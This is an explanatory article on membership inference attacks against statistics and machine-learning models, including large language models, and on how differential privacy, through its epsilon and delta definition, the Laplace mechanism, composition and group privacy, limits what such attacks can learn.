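# How differential privacy limits the inference that a person's data was used, and why correlated data weaken the protection

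## Membership inference: learning that a person's data was used

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on algorithms that compute something from personal data and publish the result, such as a table of statistics or a trained machine-learning model. Roughly, it requires the result to be nearly the same whether or not any one person's data was used. Its most direct use is against membership inference, which means working out from a published result whether a particular person's data was used to produce it. People whose data was used are members of the dataset, and everyone else is a non-member.

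The attacker in this setting usually has the person's record already, or enough of it to run a test, and wants to know whether it was in the dataset. Learning this can harm the person. MIT's *Data Privacy and Security*, a set of course notes, gives the standard example of a hospital that trains a model only on patients with HIV. Anyone who can show that Ann was in the training data has learned her diagnosis, even if the model never outputs anything about her.

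How much membership reveals about a person depends on what the members have in common. Membership in a dataset of every adult in the country reveals nothing. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that membership in a health-record dataset can reveal where a patient received care, but argues that detecting membership is not a privacy harm in itself, especially when the records contain no names.

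Membership inference also excludes many things that people might call privacy breaches. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model that uncovers a strong link between a visible trait and a genetic disease. Anyone can then draw conclusions about every person with the trait, including people who never contributed data. No useful model can avoid this, because its purpose is to find such links. Membership inference concerns only the extra risk people take by letting their own data be used.

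### From an exact count to a trained model

The simplest attack is to subtract one published count from another. Suppose an HIV clinic publishes the exact number of people on its register every month. The March count is 1,000. Ann moves to another city at the end of the month, and the April count is 999. A neighbour who knows that Ann moved and that nobody else joined or left the register can conclude that she was a patient, because otherwise the count would still be 1,000. The clinic named nobody, and a rule against publishing small counts would not have helped, because both counts are large. The neighbour needs to know a lot for this to work, but the clinic can't check what its neighbours know.

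Averages over many people can reveal whether a particular person's data were used, although geneticists long assumed that an average was much safer than a pair of counts. Studies of disease genes used to publish, for each of several hundred thousand sites in the genome, the share of participants' gene copies that carried a given variant. In 2008, *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, by Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, showed that these averages could be used to detect participants. The test compares a person's genome with the pool of participants and with a reference population of similar ancestry, and checks at each site which of the two is closer to the person.

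Suppose 30% of gene copies in the population carry a variant, and both of Ann's copies do. If she is one of 100 people in the pool, her presence raises the pool's expected share from 30% to 30.7%. Chance variation between pools at a single site is several times larger than that, so one site can't show that she is in the pool. Over 500,000 sites, the small shifts towards Ann add up while the chance errors mostly cancel. In laboratory mixtures, Homer and colleagues could detect people who had supplied less than 0.1% of the DNA.

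A trained model is also a summary of its data, though a far more complicated one. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error on the training records, so the model usually makes smaller errors on those records than on new ones of the same kind. When the gap is wide, the model has overfitted. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, turned this gap into an attack that needs very little computing. To find out whether a model that predicts diagnoses from symptoms was trained on Ann's record, the attacker proceeds as follows.

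1. Query the model with Ann's symptoms and note the probability that it assigns to each possible diagnosis.
2. Measure the error on her true diagnosis. The usual measure, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.98 gives a loss of about 0.02, and a probability of 0.60 gives about 0.51.
3. Compare the loss with a threshold, for instance the model's average loss on its training data, which publishers sometimes report. Below the threshold, guess "member". Above it, guess "non-member".

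This loss-threshold attack is unreliable on records that are easy to predict. Any competent model will give a low loss to a textbook case of influenza even if that patient was not in the training data, and the attacker will then wrongly label the patient a member.

Shokri and colleagues had published a way to handle this a year earlier. Their attacker trains several "shadow" models that imitate the target, using the attacker's own similar data. The attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, so they can train a classifier on how the outputs differ between members and non-members. The classifier then predicts, from the target's output on Ann's record, whether that record was in the target's training data. Shokri and colleagues tested this on models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had built from 10,000 retail customers' records. Median accuracy was 94% against Google's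 models and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for random guessing. Against models trained on Texas hospital discharge records, accuracy was above 70%.

### Hits and false alarms

Accuracy does not show which kind of mistake an attack makes, and this matters a great deal to the attacker. Suppose the attacker tests 100 members and 100 non-members. The true positive rate is the share of members the attacker labels as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members the attacker labels as members. Yeom and colleagues subtract the false positive rate from the true positive rate to get the membership advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. The figures for the loss threshold below are invented.

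| Attack | Members labelled "member" (of 100) | Non-members labelled "member" (of 100) | True positive rate | False positive rate | Membership advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Loss threshold, loose | 80 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Loss threshold, strict | 20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Subtracting exact counts | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The loose threshold has the larger advantage but is often less useful to an attacker. Suppose the 100 members live in a town with 10,000 other people, and the attacker tests everyone. The loose threshold flags 80 members and 3,000 non-members as members, so fewer than 3 in 100 of the people flagged are members. The strict threshold flags 20 members and 100 non-members, so 1 in 6 is a member. Researchers therefore now tend to report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate, such as 1%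 or 0.1%.

Even strong attacks are weaker when members are rare. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) re-examined the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*. LiRA, which descends from the shadow-model method, compares the target model's loss on a record with the losses of many models trained with and without it. When members were rare and the target model did not overfit, the share of accusations that were correct fell from nearly 100% to much lower levels.

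Researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC), which summarizes an attack's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

Yeom and colleagues proved a link between advantage and overfitting. Suppose an attacker ignores the probabilities and guesses "member" whenever the model's answer is right. If the model is right on 95% of its training records and 80% of new ones, the true positive rate is 0.95, the false positive rate is 0.80, and the advantage is 0.15, which is exactly the gap in accuracy. So a classifier that overfits always leaks membership to some degree.

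A model that generalizes well can still reveal whose data it was trained on. The same paper describes a training algorithm designed to leak membership, which uses a secret key to derive extra records from the real ones and adds them to the training set. The resulting models did almost as well on new data as normally trained ones, but anyone with the key could query for the added records and learn who was in the training set.

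### Attacks on large undefended models

Most of these measurements come from experiments in which researchers already know whose data was used, because they trained the model themselves or its training data is public. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues wrote in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (2020) that they knew of no public case of a membership inference attack on a machine-learning model in real use.

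Membership inference results for large language models depend heavily on how experimenters choose the non-members. Several early benchmarks used old web pages as members and pages written after the model's training as non-members. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a classifier can score a high AUC on such a test without querying the model, just by telling old text from new. It also reports that when Michael Duan and colleagues removed this mismatch in 2024, using models of up to 12 billion parameters, the attacks did barely better than chance. Duan and colleagues attributed this to the size of the training corpus, most of which the model processes about once, and to near-duplicate texts that make the distinction between members and non-members unclear.

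The most careful benchmark so far, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), gives a somewhat higher figure. It tests attacks on OLMo 2, a family of models of 1 to 32 billion parameters whose training data is public. Shi and colleagues matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, and confirmed that a classifier that saw only the text scored about 0.50. The best two of the 18 attacks each reached an average AUC of 0.68. One of them, a loss attack that corrects for how well the text compresses, is among the oldest and simplest. Without the matching, AUCs rose for some attacks and fell for others, by as much as 0.42, which makes many older scores hard to interpret.

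Some data were much more exposed than the average of 0.68 indicates. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the best attack reached 0.99 against the 32-billion-parameter model. Maths discussions from web forums were no easier to detect than other text, and repetition in the training data did not explain the difference.

Most of these attacks skip the shadow models to save computation, which might be the only reason they do poorly. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters and ran LiRA with 128 of them per attack. LiRA clearly beat guessing. In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 texts with the most member-like scores were members, where chance would give about 500. But under ordinary training, with a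 single pass over the data, AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size. Ten passes raised it from 0.573 to 0.797 for one model. Nobody has run the same test on models of the size that companies now sell, because training the extra models would be too expensive.

Repeated passes over a small dataset are normal in fine-tuning, where a developer takes an existing model and trains it further on, for example, a company's own documents. Attacks on fine-tuned models can be very effective. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, compare the fine-tuned model with the public model it started from, looking only at the words the fine-tuned model fails to predict. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, fine-tuned on news articles, they identified 99.0% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. When they fine-tuned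 the same model with LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on, the figure dropped to 17.6%, still far more than the 1% that guessing would give.

*Disparate Privacy Risks from Medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk from membership inference attacks for each patient. According to MCML (2026), the Munich machine-learning centre, the attacks failed for a large proportion of patients, which is why earlier studies that measured only average risk had found medical models fairly safe. But for some patients the attacks often succeeded. Models with greater capacity had more of these patients, and patients from underrepresented groups were more likely to be affected.

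MIT's notes list several defences against membership inference that sound reasonable, such as rounding the model's probabilities, releasing only the top few answers, or training in a way that discourages overfitting. According to the notes, many such ideas do not work. A developer can only test a defence against attacks that already exist, and a later attack may be much stronger. On a small model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the best earlier attack that Ilić and colleagues tried found 17.5% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, while their own found 66.3%. A developer who had released that model because of the lower figure could not have taken it back. To avoid this problem, the developer needs an algorithm with a property that defeats every such attack, including those that nobody has invented yet.

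## The definition of differential privacy

An output is evidence that a dataset includes Ann only if the output was more likely to appear with her record than without it. If a clinic publishes a figure that would have been equally likely without Ann's record, a neighbour who reads it learns nothing about whether she is a patient. If the figure was slightly more likely with her record, the neighbour has weak evidence that she is a patient. Differential privacy (DP) limits this difference in likelihood for every person and every output an algorithm could publish.

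Differential privacy limits the effect of a person's taking part in a database, which is a weaker goal than the one the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977. Dalenius wanted nobody to be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they could not learn without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that a useful database cannot meet this goal when attackers may have outside information. In Dwork's example, people's exact heights are secret, and the attacker knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If a database publishes average heights by nationality, the attacker can work out Gross's height, even if Gross is not in the database. Dwork therefore proposed a relative promise, that any given disclosure should be about as likely whether or not the person takes part.

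### Why the output has to be random

Rounding a clinic's patient count to the nearest ten hides whether Ann is a patient only for some counts. If the clinic has 98 patients including Ann, it publishes 100, and it would also publish 100 without her. If it has 95 including Ann, it publishes 100, but without her it would have 94 and publish 90. A neighbour who knows about the other 94 patients and sees the 100 can be certain that Ann is the 95th.

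Every deterministic algorithm, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same data, has this weakness unless its output doesn't depend on the data. If the output does depend on the data, at least two datasets give different outputs. Removing or adding one record at a time can turn one of these datasets into the other. The output must change at some step, and the datasets before and after that step differ in a single record. An attacker who has narrowed the possibilities to those two datasets can tell from the output which is the real one.

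The algorithm therefore has to make random choices, so that the same data can produce different outputs. Researchers use the term "mechanism" for a randomised algorithm that takes in a dataset and publishes an output. Randomness alone is not enough, since a mechanism could flip a coin and publish Ann's record if it lands heads. If a mechanism could publish an output with Ann in the data, it must also be able to publish that output without her, with a similar probability.

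### The epsilon condition

In 2006 Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, turned this idea into a formal condition, which they called ε-indistinguishability. The name "differential privacy" came slightly later, at the suggestion of Michael Schroeder. A mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

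Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

- M(D) is the random output that the mechanism produces from the dataset D.
- D and D′ are neighbouring datasets, which differ in one unit of data. D might be the clinic's register with Ann, and D′ the same register without her.
- S is any collection of outputs that an attacker might look for, such as "every figure above 99.5". The expression Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the probability that the output falls in that collection.
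- ε (epsilon) is a positive number that the data holder chooses, and e is the constant 2.718. The factor e^ε is the most by which the two probabilities may differ.

D and D′ can swap places, so the limit works in both directions. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no output may be more than 1.65 times as likely with Ann as without her, or the reverse. For small ε, e^ε is close to 1 + ε, so an ε of 0.1 allows a difference of roughly 10%. Writing the factor as a power of e is convenient because when factors multiply, their epsilons add.

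The probabilities in the condition come only from the mechanism's random choices, so they involve no assumption about who tends to register at the clinic or what the neighbour believes beforehand. Unlike the exact counts, the mechanism therefore limits what an attacker can infer even if the attacker knows everyone else on the register, or has complete copies of both D and D′ and only wants to know which one the clinic used.

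The condition also covers every pair of neighbours, including registers that the clinic will never have. DP is therefore a property of the algorithm, and nobody can tell whether a published figure of 102.3 satisfies it without knowing how the clinic produced the figure. Earlier definitions like k-anonymity instead test the published data. Under k-anonymity, each combination of identifying details, such as age and postcode, must appear at least k times. Desfontaines and Pejó (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of about 200 variants of DP, point out that a dataset can pass such a test and still leak information through the way its publisher produced it.

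### Why the limit is a ratio, and what delta adds

Differential privacy limits the ratio of the two probabilities because limiting their difference, though simpler, could leave some people's data fully exposed. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017) show this in the journal version of *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, with an example that they compare to a lottery. If a clinic with 1,000 patients published each patient's full record with probability 1 in 1,000, adding Ann to the register would change the probability of any set of outputs by at most 0.001. Yet the clinic would publish one patient's full record, on average, each time it did this.

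Demanding a much smaller difference would make the output useless. If each removal of a patient from a register of 1,000 changed the probabilities by far less than 0.001, the clinic would publish much the same thing even after all 1,000 removals, when it had no patients left. A limit on the ratio rules out the lottery however small the chance of publication, because the clinic could never publish Ann's record if she were not in the data, and the ratio is then infinite. This limit still allows useful statistics at modest values of ε.

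Many mechanisms in practical use nonetheless need a small additive allowance. Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006), in *Our Data, Ourselves*, added one, which researchers now write as δ (delta):

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A mechanism that meets this condition is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and setting δ to zero gives the original definition. A positive δ lets the mechanism break the ratio limit in rare cases, and those cases can be as bad as the lottery, which satisfies the condition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. Data holders should therefore choose a δ far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset. If the clinic with 1,000 patients sets δ to one in a million, the worst lottery the condition allows would expose somebody about once in 1,000 releases.

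In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) discuss the argument that a method is good enough if it exposes only a few participants. They think the argument has some merit as a judgement about harms and benefits, but note that those few may be unusual people who need privacy most.

δ covers the amount by which an output's probability exceeds what e^ε allows. People often describe it as the probability that the ratio goes over e^ε, but Desfontaines and Pejó explain that this describes a different definition, probabilistic DP. Suppose an output has probability 0.20 with Ann's data and 0.10 without it, and ε is 0.5. The ratio is 2, which is over the limit of 1.65. The limit would allow a probability of 0.165 with Ann's data, so δ has to cover the excess of 0.035. The probability of going over the limit is 0.20, because that is the probability of seeing this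 output with Ann's data.

When δ is greater than zero, the condition must cover sets of outputs, not just single ones. Suppose a mechanism publishes the entire register together with a random twelve-digit number. Each exact output has a probability of one in a trillion, so the mechanism would satisfy a condition applied only to single outputs, with a δ of one in a trillion. But the set of all outputs that contain Ann's record has probability 1 with her in the register and 0 without her, so the mechanism fails the real condition. When δ is zero, checking single outputs is enough, because the probability of a set is the sum of the probabilities of its members.

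### Two ways to define neighbours

The definition depends on which datasets count as neighbours, and there are two common conventions. In the 2006 paper, all datasets have the same fixed size and neighbours differ in the contents of one record, so one might contain Ann's record where the other contains somebody else's. In the journal version, one neighbour is made from the other by adding or removing a record. This convention applies directly to membership, because it compares a dataset that includes Ann with one that doesn't.

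The replacement version protects the contents of a record but not the size of the dataset. A clinic could publish its exact number of patients every month and satisfy this version with ε = 0 each time, because replacing one patient with another doesn't change the number, but subtracting April's count from March's would still expose Ann.

An add-or-remove guarantee also holds for replacement, but at twice the epsilon. Replacing Ann with Bob amounts to removing Ann and then adding Bob, and each step can change a probability by up to a factor of e^ε. The reverse doesn't hold, as the exact monthly counts show. So an epsilon of 1 can mean different things in two products, depending on which convention each developer used.

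The data holder also has to choose the unit of privacy, which is what counts as one person's contribution. If the clinic keeps a separate record for each visit, and neighbouring datasets differ in one visit, the limit applies to a single visit, not to Ann's whole history. In a network, the unit might be one connection or one person with all their connections, and this choice greatly changes the guarantee.

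From here on, neighbours differ by the addition or removal of one record, unless the text notes otherwise.

### Adding noise to a count

Suppose a clinic has 100 patients including Ann and would have 99 without her. It wants to publish the count with ε = 0.5. Using the standard method, the Laplace mechanism, the clinic adds a random number to the true count and publishes the sum.

The size of the noise depends on the sensitivity of the count, which is the most the count can change between any two neighbouring datasets. Adding or removing one patient changes a count by at most 1, so its sensitivity is 1. Sensitivity depends on the calculation, not on the clinic's particular register, and the clinic can't choose it as it chooses ε.

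The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, whose curve has a sharp peak at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its density, which is the height of the curve at a value y, is

(1/2λ) × e^(−|y|/λ)

where λ is the scale. The Laplace mechanism sets λ to the sensitivity divided by ε, which here is 1/0.5 = 2. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8. (The 2006 paper gives the standard deviation as λ itself, and the journal version corrects this.) The clinic might publish 102.3 one time and 98.1 another.

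The noise can take any value, so each exact figure has probability zero and the comparison has to use probability densities. The density is centred on 100 with Ann's data and on 99 without it.

| Published figure | Density with Ann | Density without Ann | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.61 |
| 99 | 0.152 | 0.250 | 0.61 |
| 99.5 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.152 | 1.65 |
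| 105 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 1.65 |

The ratio never goes above 1.65 or below 0.61, which are e^0.5 and e^−0.5. For a published figure t, dividing the first density by the second gives

e^((|t − 99| − |t − 100|)/2)

The distances from t to 99 and from t to 100, |t − 99| and |t − 100|, differ by at most 1 because 99 and 100 are one apart. The exponent therefore stays between −0.5 and 0.5 for every t. Adding up the densities over any set of figures preserves this limit, so the mechanism meets the definition for every set S. The same argument works for any calculation with a known sensitivity, because the scale grows in proportion to the sensitivity.

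The noise does not grow with the size of the register. A standard deviation of 2.8 is almost 3% of a count of 100, but 0.03% of a count of 10,000. Statistics about large groups can therefore be private and accurate, while counts of a few people become nearly useless. The choice of ε matters more, as the figures below show for a count of any size.

| ε | Largest ratio (e^ε) | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that rounding the published figure gives the exact count |
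|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 14.1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.8 | 22% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.4 | 39% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.28 | 92% |

At ε = 5 the mechanism still satisfies the definition, but anyone who rounds the figure will usually recover the exact count.

A table of patients by age group has a sensitivity of 1, however many groups it has, because each patient appears in only one. (Under the replacement convention it is 2, because changing a patient's age group lowers one entry and raises another.) Other calculations can have larger sensitivities. Counts of 20 different illnesses could have a sensitivity of 20, if one patient might have all of them. The total of all patients' bills has no finite sensitivity, because one bill could be any size. The clinic would have to cap each bill first, say at $10,000, and with ε = 0.5 it would then add noise of scale $20,000.

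Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, can't satisfy the definition without a δ. A Laplace curve falls by the same proportion with every step away from the centre, so shifting it by 1 never changes the density by more than a fixed factor. A bell curve falls by a growing proportion, so far enough into the tails a shift of 1 changes the density by more than any finite ε allows. Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that a wide enough bell curve makes the total probability of outputs that exceed the ε limit smaller than any chosen δ. Their bound for a count with ε = 0.5 and δ of one in a million gives a standard deviation of about 11, compared with 2.8 for Laplace noise. Gaussian noise is still useful, partly because its extreme values are so rare, and it is the usual choice for training models.

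Mechanisms with the same ε can differ widely in accuracy. Randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, doesn't require people to trust whoever collects the data. Each person answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer otherwise. Someone whose true answer is yes is three times as likely to say "yes" as someone whose true answer is no, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. With 10,000 respondents, the estimated number of true yeses has a standard deviation of up to about 87. A trusted clinic that used the Laplace mechanism with the same ε would get a standard deviation of about 1.3.

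### What an attacker can do with the output

Every mechanism that satisfies the definition has several properties that follow from it, including composition, post-processing immunity and group privacy (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, *Differential Privacy*, 2024).

Post-processing, which means doing anything to an output without going back to the data, can't weaken the guarantee. Suppose a neighbour sees the clinic's noisy count and accuses Ann if it is above 99.5. The definition already limits how much more likely a count above 99.5 is with Ann's data than without it, so the same limit applies to the accusation. This holds for any other rule, because each conclusion corresponds to the set of outputs that lead to it. If the rule makes random choices of its own, the argument applies to each possible result of those choices, and so to their average.

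The same limit applies to any processing of the output that doesn't use the data again. It therefore covers comparing losses with a threshold, training shadow models and methods not yet invented. Testing defences against known attacks can't guarantee this. The clinic can also round 102.3 to 102 or replace a negative count with zero without weakening privacy. But it can't check the noisy figure against the real register and draw again if the error looks too large, because that uses the data a second time.

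### Repeated releases

An attacker who can ask the same question many times can average out the noise. Suppose a neighbour knows that the clinic has 99 patients other than Ann, and the clinic answers every request for its count with fresh noise at ε = 0.5. The neighbour guesses that Ann is a patient if the answer is above 99.5, and that she isn't otherwise. With one answer, this guess is right about 61% of the time. With the average of 100 answers, it is right about 96% of the time, because the errors mostly cancel and the standard deviation falls to 0.28.

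The definition also limits the total privacy loss from several releases. If the noise is independent, the probability of getting one particular answer and then another is the product of their separate probabilities. Removing Ann's data changes each probability by a factor of at most e^ε, so it changes the product by a factor of at most e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε). For k releases the limit is e^(kε), and if the releases have different epsilons, the total epsilon is at most their sum. This property is called composition. It holds even if the attacker chooses each question after seeing the previous answers, because the limit on the next answer applies whatever the earlier answers were.

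For 100 answers at ε = 0.5 each, the total ε is 50, and e^50 is about 5 followed by 21 zeros, which is effectively no protection. To keep the total at 0.5, the clinic would have to give each answer an ε of 0.005 and add noise with a standard deviation of 283. Averaging all 100 answers would then leave an error of about 28, ten times that of a single answer at ε = 0.5. Drawing the noise once and giving everybody the same figure is much better, and it adds nothing to the total because repeating an old output is post-processing.

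Data holders therefore often treat ε as a budget, fixing a total in advance, subtracting the ε of each release and stopping before the total runs out. If the clinic from the previous section published its register count every month at ε = 0.5, the total for a patient who stayed all year would be at most 6, which allows a ratio of about 400. But subtracting April's figure from March's would no longer expose Ann, because the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 4 and her departure changes the true count by only 1.

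The sum also covers releases by organisations that do not coordinate. In the journal version, Dwork and colleagues give the example of two hospitals with overlapping patients, each of which runs its own ε-differentially private analysis. Together, the two results satisfy the definition with 2ε. Many other definitions of privacy do not compose, so two releases that each satisfy such a definition can reveal a great deal when combined.

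Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues proved that when δ is non-zero, the combined privacy parameters for T uses of a mechanism are at most Tε and Tδ. These sums are worst-case limits, and researchers have since proved tighter ones for long sequences of releases, usually by accepting a slightly larger δ to get a much smaller ε. But no accounting method removes the underlying problem. Dwork and Roth stress that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy under any method, including those unrelated to DP.

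### Several records at once

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, but it also implies a weaker limit for groups. Suppose Ann, her partner and their two children are patients at the clinic with 100 people on its register. Removing the family one person at a time takes the count from 100 to 99, 98, 97 and 96. Each step is between neighbours, so it can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^0.5. The four steps together can change it by a factor of at most e^2, or about 7.4. In general, the limit for k records is kε, which researchers call group privacy.

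The Laplace mechanism reaches this limit. The probability density of publishing 100 is 7.4 times as high when the true count is 100 as when it is 96. A neighbour who wants to know whether the whole family is on the register can therefore get stronger evidence than one who asks only about Ann. The same calculation applies to one person with several records. If the clinic protects single visits at ε = 0.5 and Ann has made four visits, the limit for her whole history is ε = 2.

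The guarantee has to weaken as the group grows, or the output could not be useful. At ε = 0.5, the limit for all 100 patients together is e^50, which allows a count of 100 patients to look very different from a count of an empty clinic, as it should. A data holder who wants to protect families of up to four at ε = 0.5 can run the mechanism with ε = 0.125, which makes the noise four times as large.

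Delta grows much faster than epsilon along the chain. Each step adds another δ and multiplies the δ from the steps after it by e^ε. For the family of four at ε = 0.5, the total is nearly 10 times the original δ. For a group of 20, it is about 34,000 times, so a δ of one in a million becomes about 0.034.

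## How the definition limits a membership guess

Turning the limit on likelihoods into a limit on guessing requires an assumption about what the attacker knows, and the usual one is that the attacker is as well informed as possible. Damien Desfontaines, on the blog *Ted is writing things*, gives the attacker the whole database except the target's record, which leaves two candidate databases, one with the target and one without. For the clinic, this attacker is a neighbour who knows the other 99 patients by name and exactly how the clinic adds its noise, and wants to find out whether Ann is the hundredth. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, call this the strong adversary. Few real attackers know so much, and the limits below apply to less informed attackers only if people's records are independent of one another.

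### The odds before and after the output

Suppose the neighbour already has some idea of how likely Ann is to be a patient. It is easiest to express this as odds, which are the probability that she is a member divided by the probability that she is not. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and a probability of 1% means odds of 1/99. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then takes a simple form:

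odds after the output = odds before × Pr[output with Ann's record] / Pr[output without it]

Differential privacy limits the fraction. When δ is zero, it always lies between e^−ε and e^ε, so no output can multiply or divide the neighbour's odds by more than e^ε.

If the neighbour starts at 50% and the clinic publishes 102.3 with ε = 0.5, the ratio is 1.65. This raises the odds from 1 to 1.65 and the probability to 1.65/2.65, or 62%, the highest any published figure could make it. A figure of 99.7 would have raised it only to 55%, and 95 would have lowered it to 38%.

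For a starting probability p, the highest probability that the neighbour can reach is

e^ε × p / (1 − p + e^ε × p)

| ε | Most the odds can grow | Highest probability, starting from 50% | Lowest probability, starting from 50% | Highest probability, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% | 47.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 times | 73% | 27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.39 times | 88% | 12% | 6.9% |
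| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 0.03% | 96.8% |

How much a neighbour's belief can rise depends on where it starts. At ε = 1, a neighbour who gave Ann a 1% chance of being a patient can reach at most 2.7%, and should still think that she probably isn't one. A neighbour who started at 50% can reach 73%. The largest possible rise at ε = 1 is about 24 percentage points, from 38% to 62%. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) proves that limiting this rise for every target and every possible database is equivalent to the original definition with δ = 0.

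The argument is older than differential privacy. According to *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, Desfontaines's thesis, it generalises an analysis of randomised response, a survey technique in which people sometimes lie at random. Data holders can also use the argument to choose ε. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) suggests that an agency decide how much taking part may raise a person's odds of exposure. In the simple case here, an agency that accepts a tripling of those odds would set ε to the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The paper argues that expressing the guarantee as a change in odds may help agencies explain it to possible participants.

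When δ is positive, the argument fails for some outputs. In the lottery that publishes each patient's full record with probability 1 in 1,000, anyone who sees Ann's record knows that she is a patient, whatever they believed before. Limits on belief that allow for a positive δ came much later. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* gives some, and *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) adds others for the convention in which neighbouring datasets differ in one replaced record.

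### The guess as a test

Bayes' rule requires a starting belief, and the clinic can't know what its neighbours believe. Statisticians avoid this problem by treating the guess as a test between two hypotheses, that Ann's record is in the data and that it isn't, and asking how often the test is wrong when each is true.

The true and false positive rates were earlier shares of a group of people, but here they are probabilities, because only Ann is in question. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the neighbour guesses "member" when Ann's record is in the data, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of the same guess when it is not. Both probabilities come from the mechanism's random choices and any that the neighbour makes.

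Any rule for guessing sorts the possible outputs into those that lead to "member" and those that lead to "non-member". Let D be the data with Ann's record and D′ the data without it. The outputs that lead to "member" form a set, whose probability is the TPR under D and the FPR under D′. Applying the definition to this set gives

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The outputs that lead to "non-member" form a set as well. Its probability is 1 − TPR under D and 1 − FPR under D′. Applying the definition to it, with D and D′ swapped, gives

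1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ

A neighbour who hardly ever accuses Ann wrongly will therefore hardly ever catch her either, and one who hardly ever misses her will often accuse her wrongly. *Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives the inequalities in the same way. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, write them as limits on the two kinds of error:

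(1 − TPR) + e^ε × FPR ≥ 1 − δ

FPR + e^ε × (1 − TPR) ≥ 1 − δ

Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou had already shown in 2010 that differential privacy implies these conditions when δ is zero. Adding the two lines gives

(1 − TPR + FPR) × (1 + e^ε) ≥ 2 × (1 − δ)

The first bracket is 1 minus the membership advantage, so rearranging gives a limit on the advantage:

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

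Humphries and colleagues derived this limit, which improved on two earlier ones. Yeom and colleagues had proved that the advantage is at most e^ε − 1 when δ = 0. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) lowered that limit to 1 − e^−ε + δe^−ε. The three limits compare as follows when δ = 0.

| ε | Humphries and colleagues | Erlingsson and colleagues | Yeom and colleagues |
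|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 6.39 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.9997 | 2,980 |

An advantage can never be more than 1, so the limit of Yeom and colleagues excludes nothing once ε passes 0.69.

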